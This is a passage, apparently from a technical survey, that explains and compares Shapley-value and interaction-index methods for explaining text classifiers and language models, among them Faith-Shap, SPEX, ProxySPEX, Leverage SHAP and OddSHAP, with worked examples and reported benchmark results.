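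Scoring is harder when words interact in groups larger than those that receive scores. Suppose that "over the moon" scores 0.6 and every part of it scores zero, so that the only interaction term is 0.6 for all three words. An explanation limited to single words and pairs has to account for this 0.6 in their scores, and the three main indices do so differently.

| Index | Each word | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
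|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The Shapley interaction index leaves the words with their ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to 0.6, so the pair scores come on top. Subtracting half of each pair's score from both its words restores the total, but each word then gets −0.1. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that such corrected scores can have the wrong sign. (For a three-way term c they give the correction as −c/3 per word, but their formula yields −c/6.)

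Their own index satisfies efficiency and keeps larger interactions out of the scores of smaller groups. If pairs are the largest groups, a word's score is simply its effect on its own. To score the pairs, one draws a random order, computes Δ for each pair at the set of words that precede both, and averages over orders. This divides each larger term equally among the pairs inside it:

$$I^{\text{Taylor}}_{ij}=\sum_{T\ni i,j}\frac{m(T)}{\binom{|T|}{2}}$$

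Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from KernelSHAP's regression instead. They add a coefficient to the linear model for every pair of words, and keep the weights and the constraint on the sum. They prove that no other weighted fit of this kind satisfies the four Shapley axioms, extended to groups. For "over the moon", predictions from the Faith-Shap scores are off by 0.1 for each of the six partial texts. Predictions from the Shapley-Taylor scores are exact for the single-word texts but off by 0.2 for each of the three two-word texts, so their total squared error is twice as large.

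Tsai and colleagues use an eleven-person game to show what Shapley-Taylor can miss. A person working alone earns 0. A team of two or more earns 1 per member, minus 0.1 per pair for friction. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, as if people worked better together. Faith-Shap gives each person about 0.95 and each pair about −0.09, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the rule for teams.

The two indices can also disagree about whether any pairs of words interact. Suppose a model scores a text 1 if it contains at least two of three words of praise, and 0 otherwise. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each word 0, while Faith-Shap gives each word 1/3 and each pair 0. Both sets of values add up to 1, so anyone who says that two words "interact" needs to name the index. Shapley-Taylor suits a reader who wants to know what words do on their own, while Faith-Shap is better for predicting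 the model's output on partial texts.

### The cost of listing every group

A text of n words has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the number of groups of up to d words grows roughly as n^d. For groups of up to three words, a 20-word text has 1,350 and a 1,000-word text has about 167 million. A regression such as Faith-Shap's has one unknown per group, so without further assumptions it needs at least as many coalitions as there are groups.

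Dhamdhere and colleagues used the exact formula for Shapley-Taylor, which requires evaluating 2^n coalitions for n words, so they first selected a few influential words with a gradient-based method. In a convolutional network for film reviews, they found an interaction in "won't be disappointed" equal to 78% of the total change in output. They also found one of 48% between "crisp" and the "A" that opens a review. "A" had almost no effect alone, and they suggest that "crisp" counts for more at the beginning of a review. But selecting words by their individual scores can discard words whose effects cancel out, such as "good" in some contexts.

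Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) write in *SPEX* that SHAP-IQ, a 2023 framework for estimating interaction indices, is limited to about 20 players. The limit depends on group size. In their experiments, they could run methods for pairs on up to 63 players, for triples on up to 31, and for groups of four on up to 15.

### A sum of plus and minus signs

SPEX (spectral explainer) avoids the list by searching for the few groups that matter. It writes the value function in *Fourier form*:

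$$v(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T)$$

Every group T has a coefficient F(T). The sum adds F(T) if an even number of the group's words are present and subtracts it if the number is odd.

Kang and colleagues use the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose the score is 0.8 when "never" and "fails" are both present or both missing, and −0.6 when only one is present, with the other four words always in place. The Fourier form needs only two coefficients, 0.1 for the empty group and 0.7 for the pair. Both words have a Shapley value of zero, because each changes the score by −1.4 if it is added first and +1.4 if it is added second. For the classifier that Kang and colleagues explained, methods that give one score per word marked both words as positive, which hides the double negative.

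The Fourier form is sometimes longer than the interaction terms used so far. "Over the moon" has one interaction term but eight Fourier coefficients, each 0.075 in size. Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier form because it is less sensitive to noise. F(T) is a signed average over all coalitions, so small irregularities in the model's output stay small, whereas an interaction term adds and subtracts many outputs without averaging them. An earlier algorithm that searched for interaction terms failed in practice for this reason.

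SPEX assumes that nearly all of the 2^n coefficients are close to zero (that is, they are *sparse*) and that the large ones belong to small groups, mostly of fewer than five words.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX gives each word a random tag of b bits. For each of the 2^b strings of b bits, it makes one masked text, which keeps only the words whose tags share a 1 with the string in an odd number of positions. It then runs the model on all these texts and takes the Fourier transform of the outputs.

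The result is 2^b bins, each holding the sum of many coefficients, and the tags determine which coefficients go into which bin. Suppose b is 3, "never" has the tag 011 and "fails" has 110. Writing a 1 where the tags differ and a 0 where they match gives 101, so the pair's coefficient goes into bin 101. If "acting" has the tag 101, its coefficient goes there too. With six words, 64 coefficients share eight bins. If only one coefficient in a bin is large, the bin's total is close to that coefficient, but SPEX still has to identify which group of words it belongs to.

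SPEX then repeats the whole batch with a fixed set of words flipped, so masks that kept these words now remove them and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped words. If SPEX flips "never", the total in bin 101 changes sign if it comes from "never" and "fails", but not if it comes from "acting".

To decode the signs, SPEX chooses which sets of words to flip using a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications. Such a code adds check bits to a message so that the receiver can locate up to t wrong bits. SPEX treats the words in the unknown group as wrong bits in a message of zeros, and the observed signs as check bits. For a text of n words, about t log₂ n batches are enough. Flipping one word at a time would also identify every group, but a thousand words would need a thousand extra batches. Each word in the group uses up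 one of the t corrections, and so does each sign misread because of noise. With t = 5, the decoder can identify a group of three words even if two signs are wrong.

Once SPEX has identified a group, it estimates the group's coefficient and subtracts it from every bin that contains it. A bin with two large coefficients may then have only one left, and the decoder can identify it in the next round. SPEX uses C = 3 independent sets of tags, so groups that share a bin under one set usually fall into different bins under another.

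These coefficients form a surrogate, a short formula that predicts the model's output for any coalition. Fixed formulas then convert the coefficients into interaction indices without further model calls.

### What the search costs

The number of model calls is about

$$C\cdot 2^b\cdot t\cdot\log_2 n.$$

With C = 3, b = 8, t = 5 and n = 1,000, this is about 38,000 calls. The actual number is 43,008, because suitable codes come only in certain lengths and the one for a thousand words needs 55 flipped batches plus the original. Doubling the length of the text adds only a few thousand calls, so SPEX suits long texts best. For twelve to fourteen words, its nominal budget is 21,504 calls, which is more than the number of possible coalitions.

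Kang and colleagues chose all the masks in advance, so the calls can run in parallel. They still consider the number of calls too high for many applications, especially with slow or expensive models.

### How well the surrogate predicts the model

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on 160 film reviews, and with Llama-3.2-3B on 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets. The players are words in DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic, and sentences in HotpotQA, where answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. For Llama, the value function measures how likely the model is to generate its original answer from the masked text.

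They measured faithfulness by R² on 10,000 random masks per text. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always predicting the average output, and a negative value is worse than that. The table compares SPEX with KernelSHAP, Banzhaf values (average marginal contributions that weight every coalition equally), and Faith-Banzhaf, which extends Banzhaf values to pairs.

| Task | Players | SPEX | Faith-Banzhaf, pairs | Banzhaf values | KernelSHAP |
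|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 512–1,013 | 0.73 | – | 0.61 | −4.78 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | – | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | – | 0.53 | −0.31 |

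Scoring pairs brings most of the improvement wherever it is feasible. On HotpotQA, scoring pairs does slightly better than SPEX for 32 to 63 sentences, and scoring triples does better than SPEX for 16 to 31 (0.72 against 0.67). SPEX has the advantage of still working on longer inputs, where the alternatives are methods that give each player one score, but it leads those methods by only 0.07 on the longest DROP passages.

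KernelSHAP's negative scores are a poor measure of how well it estimates Shapley values. The test masks remove each word with probability one half, so for a text of a thousand words, over 99% of the masks keep between 450 and 550 words. SPEX and Banzhaf regressions are fitted to exactly this kind of mask, while Shapley values give equal weight to every coalition size. The test also doesn't show how well a surrogate describes the model near the complete text, which is what most people want explained.

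Results on the longest reviews probably overstate how well SPEX scales. These reviews have up to 2,047 words, but DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens. The program presumably cut off the rest, so words far beyond the limit could not affect the score.

Removal tests use inputs closer to the complete text. Kang and colleagues used each surrogate to choose a few players whose removal should change the output most, then removed them and measured the actual change. With 32 to 63 players, SPEX did about as well as pairwise methods on film reviews and better than all other methods on DROP and HotpotQA. On longer inputs, it beat the methods that give each player a single score.

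In HotpotQA, people have also marked the sentences needed for each answer. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and calculated what share of their sentences were marked. SPEX had a higher share than third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap at every budget. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. The average share is weaker evidence than this example suggests, because an interaction can score 100% even if it omits a sentence that the answer requires.

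A case study checks SPEX's scores against a model's behavior on a modified trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from five people and pulling the lever might strain someone who hasn't stretched. Llama-3.2-3B had to judge whether "You should not pull the lever" is true, and it answered correctly in only 11.8% of 1,000 runs. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, which is about stretching, although that sentence is a reason not to pull the lever. Removing the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, consistent with those scores.

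### ProxySPEX: a tenth of the calls

SPEX does not use any relation between the groups it finds. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observed that large coefficients tend to be *hierarchical*, meaning that if a group of three words has one, its pairs usually do too. To measure this, they took the k largest coefficients for a text and checked what share of each group's subgroups with one word fewer were also on the list. The average was above 80% for film reviews and for an image-captioning task.

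Part of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier form. A term that requires all its words, like the one for "over the moon", always produces equally large coefficients for every smaller group of those words. Hierarchy is therefore a reasonable assumption for such phrases, but finding it is weaker evidence about language models than it may seem.

ProxySPEX replaces the specially designed masks and the decoder with a standard machine-learning method:

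1. Mask random sets of words and run the model on each text.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.
3. Compute the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests.
4. Refit these coefficients to the recorded outputs if cross-validation shows an improvement.

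Step 3 needs no model calls. At each split on a word, the program averages the two branches' coefficients to get those for groups without the word, and takes half their difference to get those for groups with it. Suppose a tree splits on "never" and then on "fails". The coefficients for the empty group and "fails" are 0.1 and 0.7 in the branch without "never", and 0.1 and −0.7 in the branch with it. Combining the branches gives 0.1 for the empty group, zero for each word and 0.7 for the pair, as before.

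That tree is harder to grow, because the algorithm chooses splits one at a time, according to how much each reduces the error. In this example, the average output is 0.1 with or without "never", so splitting first on "never" doesn't reduce the error, and neither does splitting first on "fails". Boosted trees therefore suit hierarchical interactions, in which single words already have some effect. Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees did poorly on an artificial function made of ten random five-word groups and no smaller ones.

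On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. The saving in time was smaller, about threefold with DistilBERT and fivefold with the larger captioning model, because fitting the trees also takes time. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a lasso regression with one score per player. The lasso stopped improving as the budget grew, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. (For the two question-answering tasks, the main text names Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix names the one with 3 billion.)

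Butler and colleagues still used many calls, between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n, or about 6,900 to 27,700 for a 400-word review. Their budget also grows faster with text length than the SPEX budget does. At a thousand words, its upper end is almost 80,000 calls, nearly twice the SPEX budget, so the tenfold saving may not carry over to much longer texts.

ProxySPEX can also treat parts of the model as players. Butler and colleagues applied it to 96 attention heads in three layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Attention heads are the components a transformer uses to relate tokens to one another. They estimated the heads' effects from 5,000 random subsets and removed the heads that seemed least useful. On held-out history questions, the reduced models were more accurate than those chosen with the lasso or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets.

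### When sparsity fails, and when readers do

Both methods depend on a few coefficients accounting for most of the model's behaviour, and Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when they don't. For reviews of more than a thousand words, SPEX found an average of 82 coefficients, with an R² of 0.71. The remaining 29% of the variation may come from many small effects that the decoder cannot separate from noise.

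The lists are also hard to read. A Fourier coefficient measures how the output depends on whether an odd or even number of the words in a group is present, which is natural for "never fails" but strange for "over the moon". Converting the coefficients to interaction terms makes "over the moon" easier to describe but complicates "never fails", and a single five-word coefficient can turn into 32 terms. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through interactions by hand is slow, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than single scores.

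In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) grade interpretation methods on five levels of evidence, from basic accuracy to experiments that confirm a method's predictions in the real world. SPEX partly meets three levels, but gets no credit for real-world confirmation or for giving different readers a clear, shared understanding of the results. Sanchez and Yu say that researchers still find complex Boolean interactions between words difficult to interpret. They also point out that the human annotations in HotpotQA are a flat list, so agreement with them can't validate the structure of an interaction.

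Bin Yu co-authored both SPEX and ProxySPEX, so the assessment does not come from a competitor, but Yu also helped develop iterative random forests, the method with the best grades. The grades are based on a brief review of published results, not an experiment with readers. These studies did not test whether people predict a language model's behaviour better with a list of interactions than with one score per word.

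## Getting more accuracy from each model call (2021–2026)

Interactions also cause the noise in estimates of ordinary Shapley values. If words never interacted, each would contribute the same amount in every order, and a single order would give all the scores exactly. An estimator can therefore gain accuracy by picking coalitions so that the effects of interactions cancel, or by modeling the interactions.

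In their 2021 conference paper on KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee found that nearly all the error was variance. They reduced it through cancellation, using *paired sampling*, which evaluates every coalition together with its complement. A program can also use their error bars to decide when to stop sampling, for example when the largest standard error is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Paired sampling reaches that threshold with fewer model calls.

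### An order and its reverse

The effect of pairing an order with its reverse is easiest to see in permutation sampling. In the order "film, good, not", the word "not" contributes −1.4 and "good" contributes 0.8. In the reverse order, "not, good, film", "not" contributes −0.2 and "good" contributes −0.4. The averages are −0.8 for "not", 0.2 for "good" and 0 for "film", which are the exact Shapley values.

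Any other order would have worked as well, because "not" comes before "good" in either an order or its reverse, but never in both. The same is true of every pair of words in any text, however far apart they are. If words interact only in pairs, one order and its reverse therefore give every word's exact Shapley value in 2n model calls, or 16 for "Nobody I know would call this film good". The coalitions formed in the reverse order are the complements of those formed in the original, so this is paired sampling applied to orders.

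Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement also makes KernelSHAP more accurate. With only {not} and {good} sampled, its regression gave "film" a score of −1.2. Adding their complements, {good, film} and {not, film}, makes all three scores exact. Mayer and Wüthrich proved in 2025 that KernelSHAP with paired sampling recovers the Shapley values of any game in which at most two players interact at once.

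### Half of the value function has no effect

Fumagalli and colleagues, whose comparison of estimators also covered SVARM, explain why pairing works for games of every kind. Any value function is the sum of an *odd* part, which changes sign when a coalition is swapped for its complement, and an *even* part, which stays the same:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(\bar S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(\bar S)}{2}$$

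Here S̄ is the complement of S. For "not good film", the eight coalitions form four pairs:

| Coalition | v | Complement | v | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | not, good, film | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| not | −0.2 | good, film | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| good | 0.8 | not, film | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| film | 0 | not, good | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The odd part is 0.3 for the empty text. Adding "not" always changes it by −0.8, adding "good" always changes it by 0.2, and adding "film" doesn't change it. The odd part is therefore an additive game whose coefficients are the Shapley values. The interaction between "not" and "good" is entirely in the even part, which is −0.3 when both words are present or both are missing and 0.3 when only one is present.

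The even part of a game does not affect its Shapley values. An even game v has the same value for a coalition and its complement. Suppose that word i enters after the words in P and before the words in Q. In the reverse order it enters after Q, so its contribution is v(Q ∪ {i}) − v(Q) = v(P) − v(P ∪ {i}), which is minus its contribution in the original order. Every order has a reverse, so the contributions cancel and the word's Shapley value is zero. By linearity, the Shapley values of any game are those of its odd part.

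Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that pairing splits KernelSHAP's regression into two separate problems, one for the odd part and one for the even part. The even part therefore no longer affects the scores.

Interactions among larger groups of words don't fully cancel in the odd part. "Over the moon" scored 0.6 only when all three words were present, so each word's exact value is 0.2. Averaging over an order and its reverse gives 0.3 to the first and last words in that order and 0 to the middle word. These estimates are still better than those from two independent orders, with a variance of 0.02 instead of 0.04.

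Pairing can also add model calls without adding information. For example, with the model that returned 1 for a text with at least two of three words of praise, the word that enters second gets the whole point, and the same word is second in the reverse order. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that pairing does not guarantee an improvement, since it halves the number of independent observations. In their tests with 10,000 calls, however, unpaired sampling did worse on every game. Musco and Witter found that pairing cut the squared error of their estimator by a factor of about four or more at every number of calls they tried.

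### Leverage SHAP: the same number of coalitions of every size

That estimator, Leverage SHAP, keeps KernelSHAP's regression but samples coalitions differently. KernelSHAP samples them in proportion to their weight in the regression, which Musco and Witter call a heuristic choice. Leverage SHAP samples them in proportion to their *leverage*, a statistical measure of how much one observation can pull the fit towards itself.

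Computing leverage normally means going through all the observations, here 2^n of them, but this regression has a simple formula for it. The leverage of a coalition of s words is proportional to the Shapley kernel w(s) multiplied by s(n − s), the number of pairs of words that the coalition separates. The kernel has s(n − s) in its denominator, so the factors cancel and leave 1/$\binom{n}{s}$. The total leverage of all coalitions of a given size is therefore the same for every size.

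The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full and the empty text.
2. Divide the remaining budget equally among the sizes from 1 to n − 1. Where a size has fewer coalitions than its share, take all of them and give the surplus to the others.
3. Draw the coalitions at random without repeats, each with its complement, and run the model on them.
4. Fit the linear model with weights that correct for the sampling, under the usual constraint on the sum.

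For a text of 100 words, splitting a budget of 2,248 coalitions evenly across sizes gives about 23 of each size. KernelSHAP would use a fifth of its draws on sizes 1 and 99. Medium-sized coalitions separate more pairs of words, by including one word and leaving out the other, so they give more information about how the words compare. As in KernelSHAP, the regression takes about mn² steps for m coalitions and n words.

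Musco and Witter prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the estimated scores fit the full regression almost as well as the exact ones, with a squared error at most 1 + ε times as large. The number of calls this requires is proportional to

$$n\log\frac{n}{\delta}+\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta},$$

which grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. The error in the scores themselves then satisfies

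$$\|\hat\varphi-\varphi\|^2\le\varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\varphi\|^2,$$

where γ is the squared error that the exact Shapley values leave in the regression, divided by the squared variation they explain. In an additive game γ is zero. The more the words interact, the larger it gets, and Musco and Witter saw accuracy fall as γ rose for every regression-based estimator they tested.

The guarantee is more useful for showing how the required number of calls grows than for setting a particular budget. For 150 words and ε = δ = 0.1, its formula gives about 16,000 calls times an unspecified constant. It can also greatly overestimate the number of calls needed. For "not good film", γ is about 1.3, yet pairing makes the scores exact because all the error that γ measures lies in the even part.

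The experiments used eight tabular datasets and boosted decision trees, for which exact Shapley values are quick to compute. Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of the KernelSHAP version in the SHAP library. With ten model calls per feature on the Communities dataset, the median squared error, divided by the squared size of the exact values, was 0.088 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.016 for the library's version and 0.009 for Leverage SHAP. The library's version already pairs coalitions and avoids repeats, so these two techniques account for more of the improvement over plain KernelSHAP than the new sampling distribution does.

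### PolySHAP: giving interactions their own terms

Pairing removes the effect of two-word interactions without estimating a single one. To deal with larger groups, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, add them to the regression:

1. Choose groups of words, such as all pairs and triples.
2. Run the model on more random coalitions than there are words and groups together.
3. Fit KernelSHAP's regression with an extra coefficient for each group, which counts only when all its members are present.
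4. Give each word its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of every group it belongs to.

The first three steps are those of Faith-Shap, applied to any chosen collection of groups, and the last converts the result into one score per word. If the regression includes all coalitions, the scores are exact for any choice of groups. This is because KernelSHAP's regression finds the additive function closest to v, and it gives the same additive function to first find the closest function in a larger family that contains the additive ones, then the additive function closest to that. With only a sample of coalitions, the larger family helps because the regression can fit the chosen interactions instead of treating them as noise.

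The PolySHAP paper proves that, under paired sampling, adding terms for all pairs of features to the KernelSHAP regression does not change the scores. The later proof about odd and even parts extends this result, showing that adding groups of four to a paired regression that already includes triples does not change the scores either.

Triples are therefore the first useful addition, but they take a lot of computation. Solving the regression takes steps proportional to m times the square of the number of terms. A 14-word text has 469 terms (words, pairs and triples), which is manageable. A 150-word review has 562,625, and the method needs more model calls than there are terms.

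### Regression MSR: fit trees, then correct them

Boosted decision trees can capture interactions without a list of groups, as in ProxySPEX. Several methods fit such trees to the model's outputs and compute the trees' Shapley values. This is fast, but the trees' values may still differ from the model's, however many calls one makes.

Regression MSR, which Witter and colleagues introduced in 2025, corrects for the difference:

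1. Run the model on random coalitions.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs.
3. Compute the trees' exact Shapley values, which needs no more model calls.
4. Estimate the Shapley values of the *residuals*, the model's outputs minus the trees' predictions, and add them to the trees' values.

The last step works because Shapley values are linear and the model is the sum of the trees and the residuals. The method uses MSR, the estimator that reuses every model call for every word, on the residuals. Applied directly to the model, MSR could give "film" a score of 1.0 just by comparing {good, film} with {not}. If the trees predict both outputs to within 0.05, the same comparison of residuals is off by at most 0.1. Most of the extra computation is fitting the trees, which takes time proportional to the number of trees, coalitions and words.

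### OddSHAP: only the terms that count

OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues built on their proof, combines trees with a regression. It uses the Fourier form, in which a group's term is odd if the group has an odd number of words and even otherwise. Terms for two, four or six words have no effect on the Shapley values, so OddSHAP leaves them out:

1. Run the model on random coalitions and their complements.
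2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs and use ProxySPEX to extract the largest Fourier coefficients of groups with three, five or more words, always an odd number.
3. Compute the odd part of the output for each pair of coalitions. Fit a regression to it with terms for the single words and the selected groups.
4. Convert the fitted coefficients F(T) into scores:

$$\hat\varphi_i=-2\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ |T|\text{ odd}}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

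For "over the moon", each single word and the group of three have a coefficient of −0.075. Each word's Shapley value is therefore −2 × (−0.075 − 0.025) = 0.2, and the coefficients of the three pairs don't affect it.

By default, OddSHAP allows one term for every ten model calls. With 1,440 calls and 14 words, that allows 144 terms, 14 for single words and 130 for groups of words. If there are fewer than ten calls per word, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the trees' Shapley values uncorrected. The regression's scores, unlike the trees', become exact once the sample includes every coalition.

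Since the number of terms grows with the number of calls, the regression work grows with the cube of the number of calls, so ten times as many calls require a thousand times as much work. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of groups when the call budget is large. Adding terms also stops helping at some point because the regression begins to fit noise.

### Equal budgets on fourteen words

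Fumagalli and colleagues compared these estimators on 30 predictions for each of eight games. In the only text game, DistilBERT predicts the sentiment of excerpts from film reviews. Each excerpt has 14 tokens, so 16,384 calls give its exact values for comparison. The table shows mean squared errors for this game and for the largest one, a tree model with 101 features. The two columns have different scales.

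| Estimator | DistilBERT, 14 tokens, 1,440 calls | Crime data, 101 features, 11,126 calls |
|---|---|---|
| MSR | 0.00075 | 36 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 2.7 |
| SVARM | 0.00037 | 15 |
| Trees without correction | 0.00036 | 5.3 |
| PolySHAP with triples | 0.000080 | – |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.13 |
| Regression MSR | 0.000031 | 0.56 |

(The paper calls these figures averages over the predictions in one place and medians in another.)

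On DistilBERT, Regression MSR's squared error is a twentieth of permutation sampling's. By the square-root rule, permutation sampling would need 28,800 calls to match this, more than it takes to evaluate every coalition once. Much of the improvement comes from the correction step. Trees alone and MSR alone do poorly, but combining them reduces the error to less than a tenth of what either achieves.

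Modelling interactions improves accuracy less on the text game than on tabular data. PolySHAP with triples is no better than Leverage SHAP on DistilBERT, whereas on a house-price dataset with 15 features it reduces the squared error a thousandfold. On DistilBERT it must fit 469 terms from 1,440 model calls, only about three outputs per term. DistilBERT's interactions may also involve larger groups. A method that treats all interactions of five or more players as zero was more accurate than OddSHAP on most of the tree models, but on DistilBERT its squared error was 0.0016, worse than permutation sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that such large interactions remain active in deep networks.

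OddSHAP has the best average rank over the eight games, 1.5 compared with 2.6 for Regression MSR. But the model being explained is a tree model in all five games with 30 or more players, and OddSHAP finds its groups by fitting trees. Witter also co-authored Leverage SHAP, PolySHAP, Regression MSR and OddSHAP, so the comparison is not independent, even though the newest method doesn't win on the text game.

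### Letting earlier outputs choose the next coalition

The estimators described so far choose coalitions without looking at any model outputs, and they treat all words alike. If the first few calls show that "film" hardly matters, evaluating both {good} and {good, film} wastes a call.

Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *ShaplEIG*, use this kind of knowledge. Their surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the output for every coalition and also says how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that two coalitions have similar outputs if they differ in few words that matter:

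$$k(S,S')=\sigma^2\prod_{j\text{ in only one of }S,\,S'}\beta_j$$

Here k is the covariance of the two outputs and σ² is their overall variance. Each word has its own factor β, between 0 and 1, which the program learns from the outputs. If β is close to 1 for "film", adding or removing that word should change the output little.

ShaplEIG starts with n + 1 random coalitions. It then scores up to 1,024 candidates by how much each one's output is expected to reduce the joint uncertainty about all the Shapley values. It runs the model on the best candidate, updates the surrogate and repeats. Each candidate's score takes all coalitions into account, unlike the common strategy of picking the coalition with the most uncertain output. That strategy often did worse here than random choice.

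With up to 512 calls, ShaplEIG was at least as accurate as Leverage SHAP, Regression MSR and the other methods on nearly all of 15 tasks, none of them involving text. However, it needs extra computation between calls to choose the next coalition, and the time this takes grows with the fourth power of the number of players and the cube of the number of calls so far. A single run to 2,048 calls could take 23 hours.

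Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, brought this down by a factor of between 233 and 1,634, with about the same accuracy overall. Their version works as follows:

1. Run the model on the empty and the full text, on each word alone, and on each text with one word missing.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the odd part of the outputs, which halves the number of observations.
3. Choose the most informative pair of complementary coalitions and run the model on both.
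4. Repeat step 3 with quick updates, and refit the β factors only when the number of calls reaches a power of two.

The additional computation took less than a minute for up to 1,024 calls, even with 111 players. It took about a minute for 2,048 calls, and about 15 minutes for 8,192 calls on the larger games.

Whether adaptive selection saves time depends on how long a model call takes. Averaged over 14 games, ShapleyOG reached OddSHAP's accuracy with fewer calls, in the best case about half as many. Suppose that it saves 2,048 calls but adds a minute of computation. The saved calls would have taken 205 seconds at 0.1 seconds each, but only 20 seconds at 0.01 seconds each. Rundel and colleagues found that, for the same total time, ShapleyOG was more accurate than all its competitors when a call took 0.1 seconds or more, while OddSHAP was faster at 0.01 seconds. The BERT classifier that Yang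 and colleagues explained took about 0.015 seconds per input, so adaptive selection would probably not have saved time there. It is more promising for large language models and for commercial services that charge for each call.

These times assume that the calls run one after another. Running them in parallel shortens the effective time per call, which favours the simpler estimators. ShapleyOG could reduce this disadvantage, because a candidate's score depends on the outputs only through the β factors. Between two refits, a program could select all the coalitions first and then evaluate them together.

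ShapleyOG's advantage is less clear on text. The only text game again has 14 words from film reviews. Among seven estimators, ShapleyOG's average rank on that game was 2.9 with 256 model calls and 1.7 with 8,192, enough to evaluate half of all coalitions. Its average rank was 1.0 at every budget on the five games with 64 or more players, but those were all tabular.

### Exact values for one kind of text classifier

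For some classifiers, knowledge of the model's formula makes sampling unnecessary. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, compute Shapley values for *product games*, in which each player j has a factor u_j and a coalition is worth the product of its members' factors. The sum over coalitions then turns into an integral:

$$\varphi_i=(u_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}(1-t+t\,u_j)\,dt$$

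To see why, suppose each other player is included independently with probability t. Player j then multiplies the value by u_j with probability t and by 1 otherwise, so its average factor is 1 − t + t·u_j. Averaging over all t from 0 to 1 gives every coalition size the same weight, as the Shapley value requires. With two players whose factors are 2 and 3, the integrals give scores of 2 and 3. These add up to 5, which is the value of both players together (6) minus the value of the empty coalition (1).

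The function inside the integral is a polynomial, so evaluating it at n/2 well-chosen points gives the exact result. Far fewer points are often enough, and the method calculates in advance how many points are needed to guarantee a given accuracy.

These text classifiers are kernel machines, which compare a text with each training text and take a weighted sum of the similarities. With the kernel that Mohammadi and colleagues used, each similarity is a product of one factor per vocabulary term. They trained the classifiers on five collections, including film reviews and text messages, and represented each text as 5,000 numbers based on word frequencies. Five or six points were enough to keep the error to at most one millionth. Explaining a text took between 1.5 and 24 seconds on an ordinary processor and between 0.4 and 4.9 seconds on a graphics processor. An earlier exact method did not finish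 any of the 100 texts within five minutes.

The players in this game are the 5,000 vocabulary terms, most of which don't occur in a given text. Removing a term sets its factor to 1, as if it matched every training text perfectly, which is another way to replace a removed term. Transformers don't have this product structure, so QuadraSHAP can't explain them, but it could supply exact values for testing sampling estimators on text with thousands of players.

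### From fourteen words to a whole review

For neural text models, the errors at equal budgets were measured on 14-word excerpts, and only some of the improvements should carry over to ordinary reviews. Pairing should carry over, because the proof that the even part drops out holds for any number of words and doesn't require the program to find any interactions. Avoiding repeated coalitions matters less in longer texts, where random draws rarely repeat anyway. Musco and Witter found that it typically halved the error with few features but had little effect with many.

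Estimators that look for interactions have a harder search in longer texts. At 100 calls per word, OddSHAP can include 130 groups in a 14-word text, which has 364 triples, and 1,350 groups in a 150-word review, which has 551,300. Its accuracy on the review depends on whether the trees it uses to select groups find the few that matter. The good results with 60 to 101 players suggest that they can, but only for models that are themselves made of trees.

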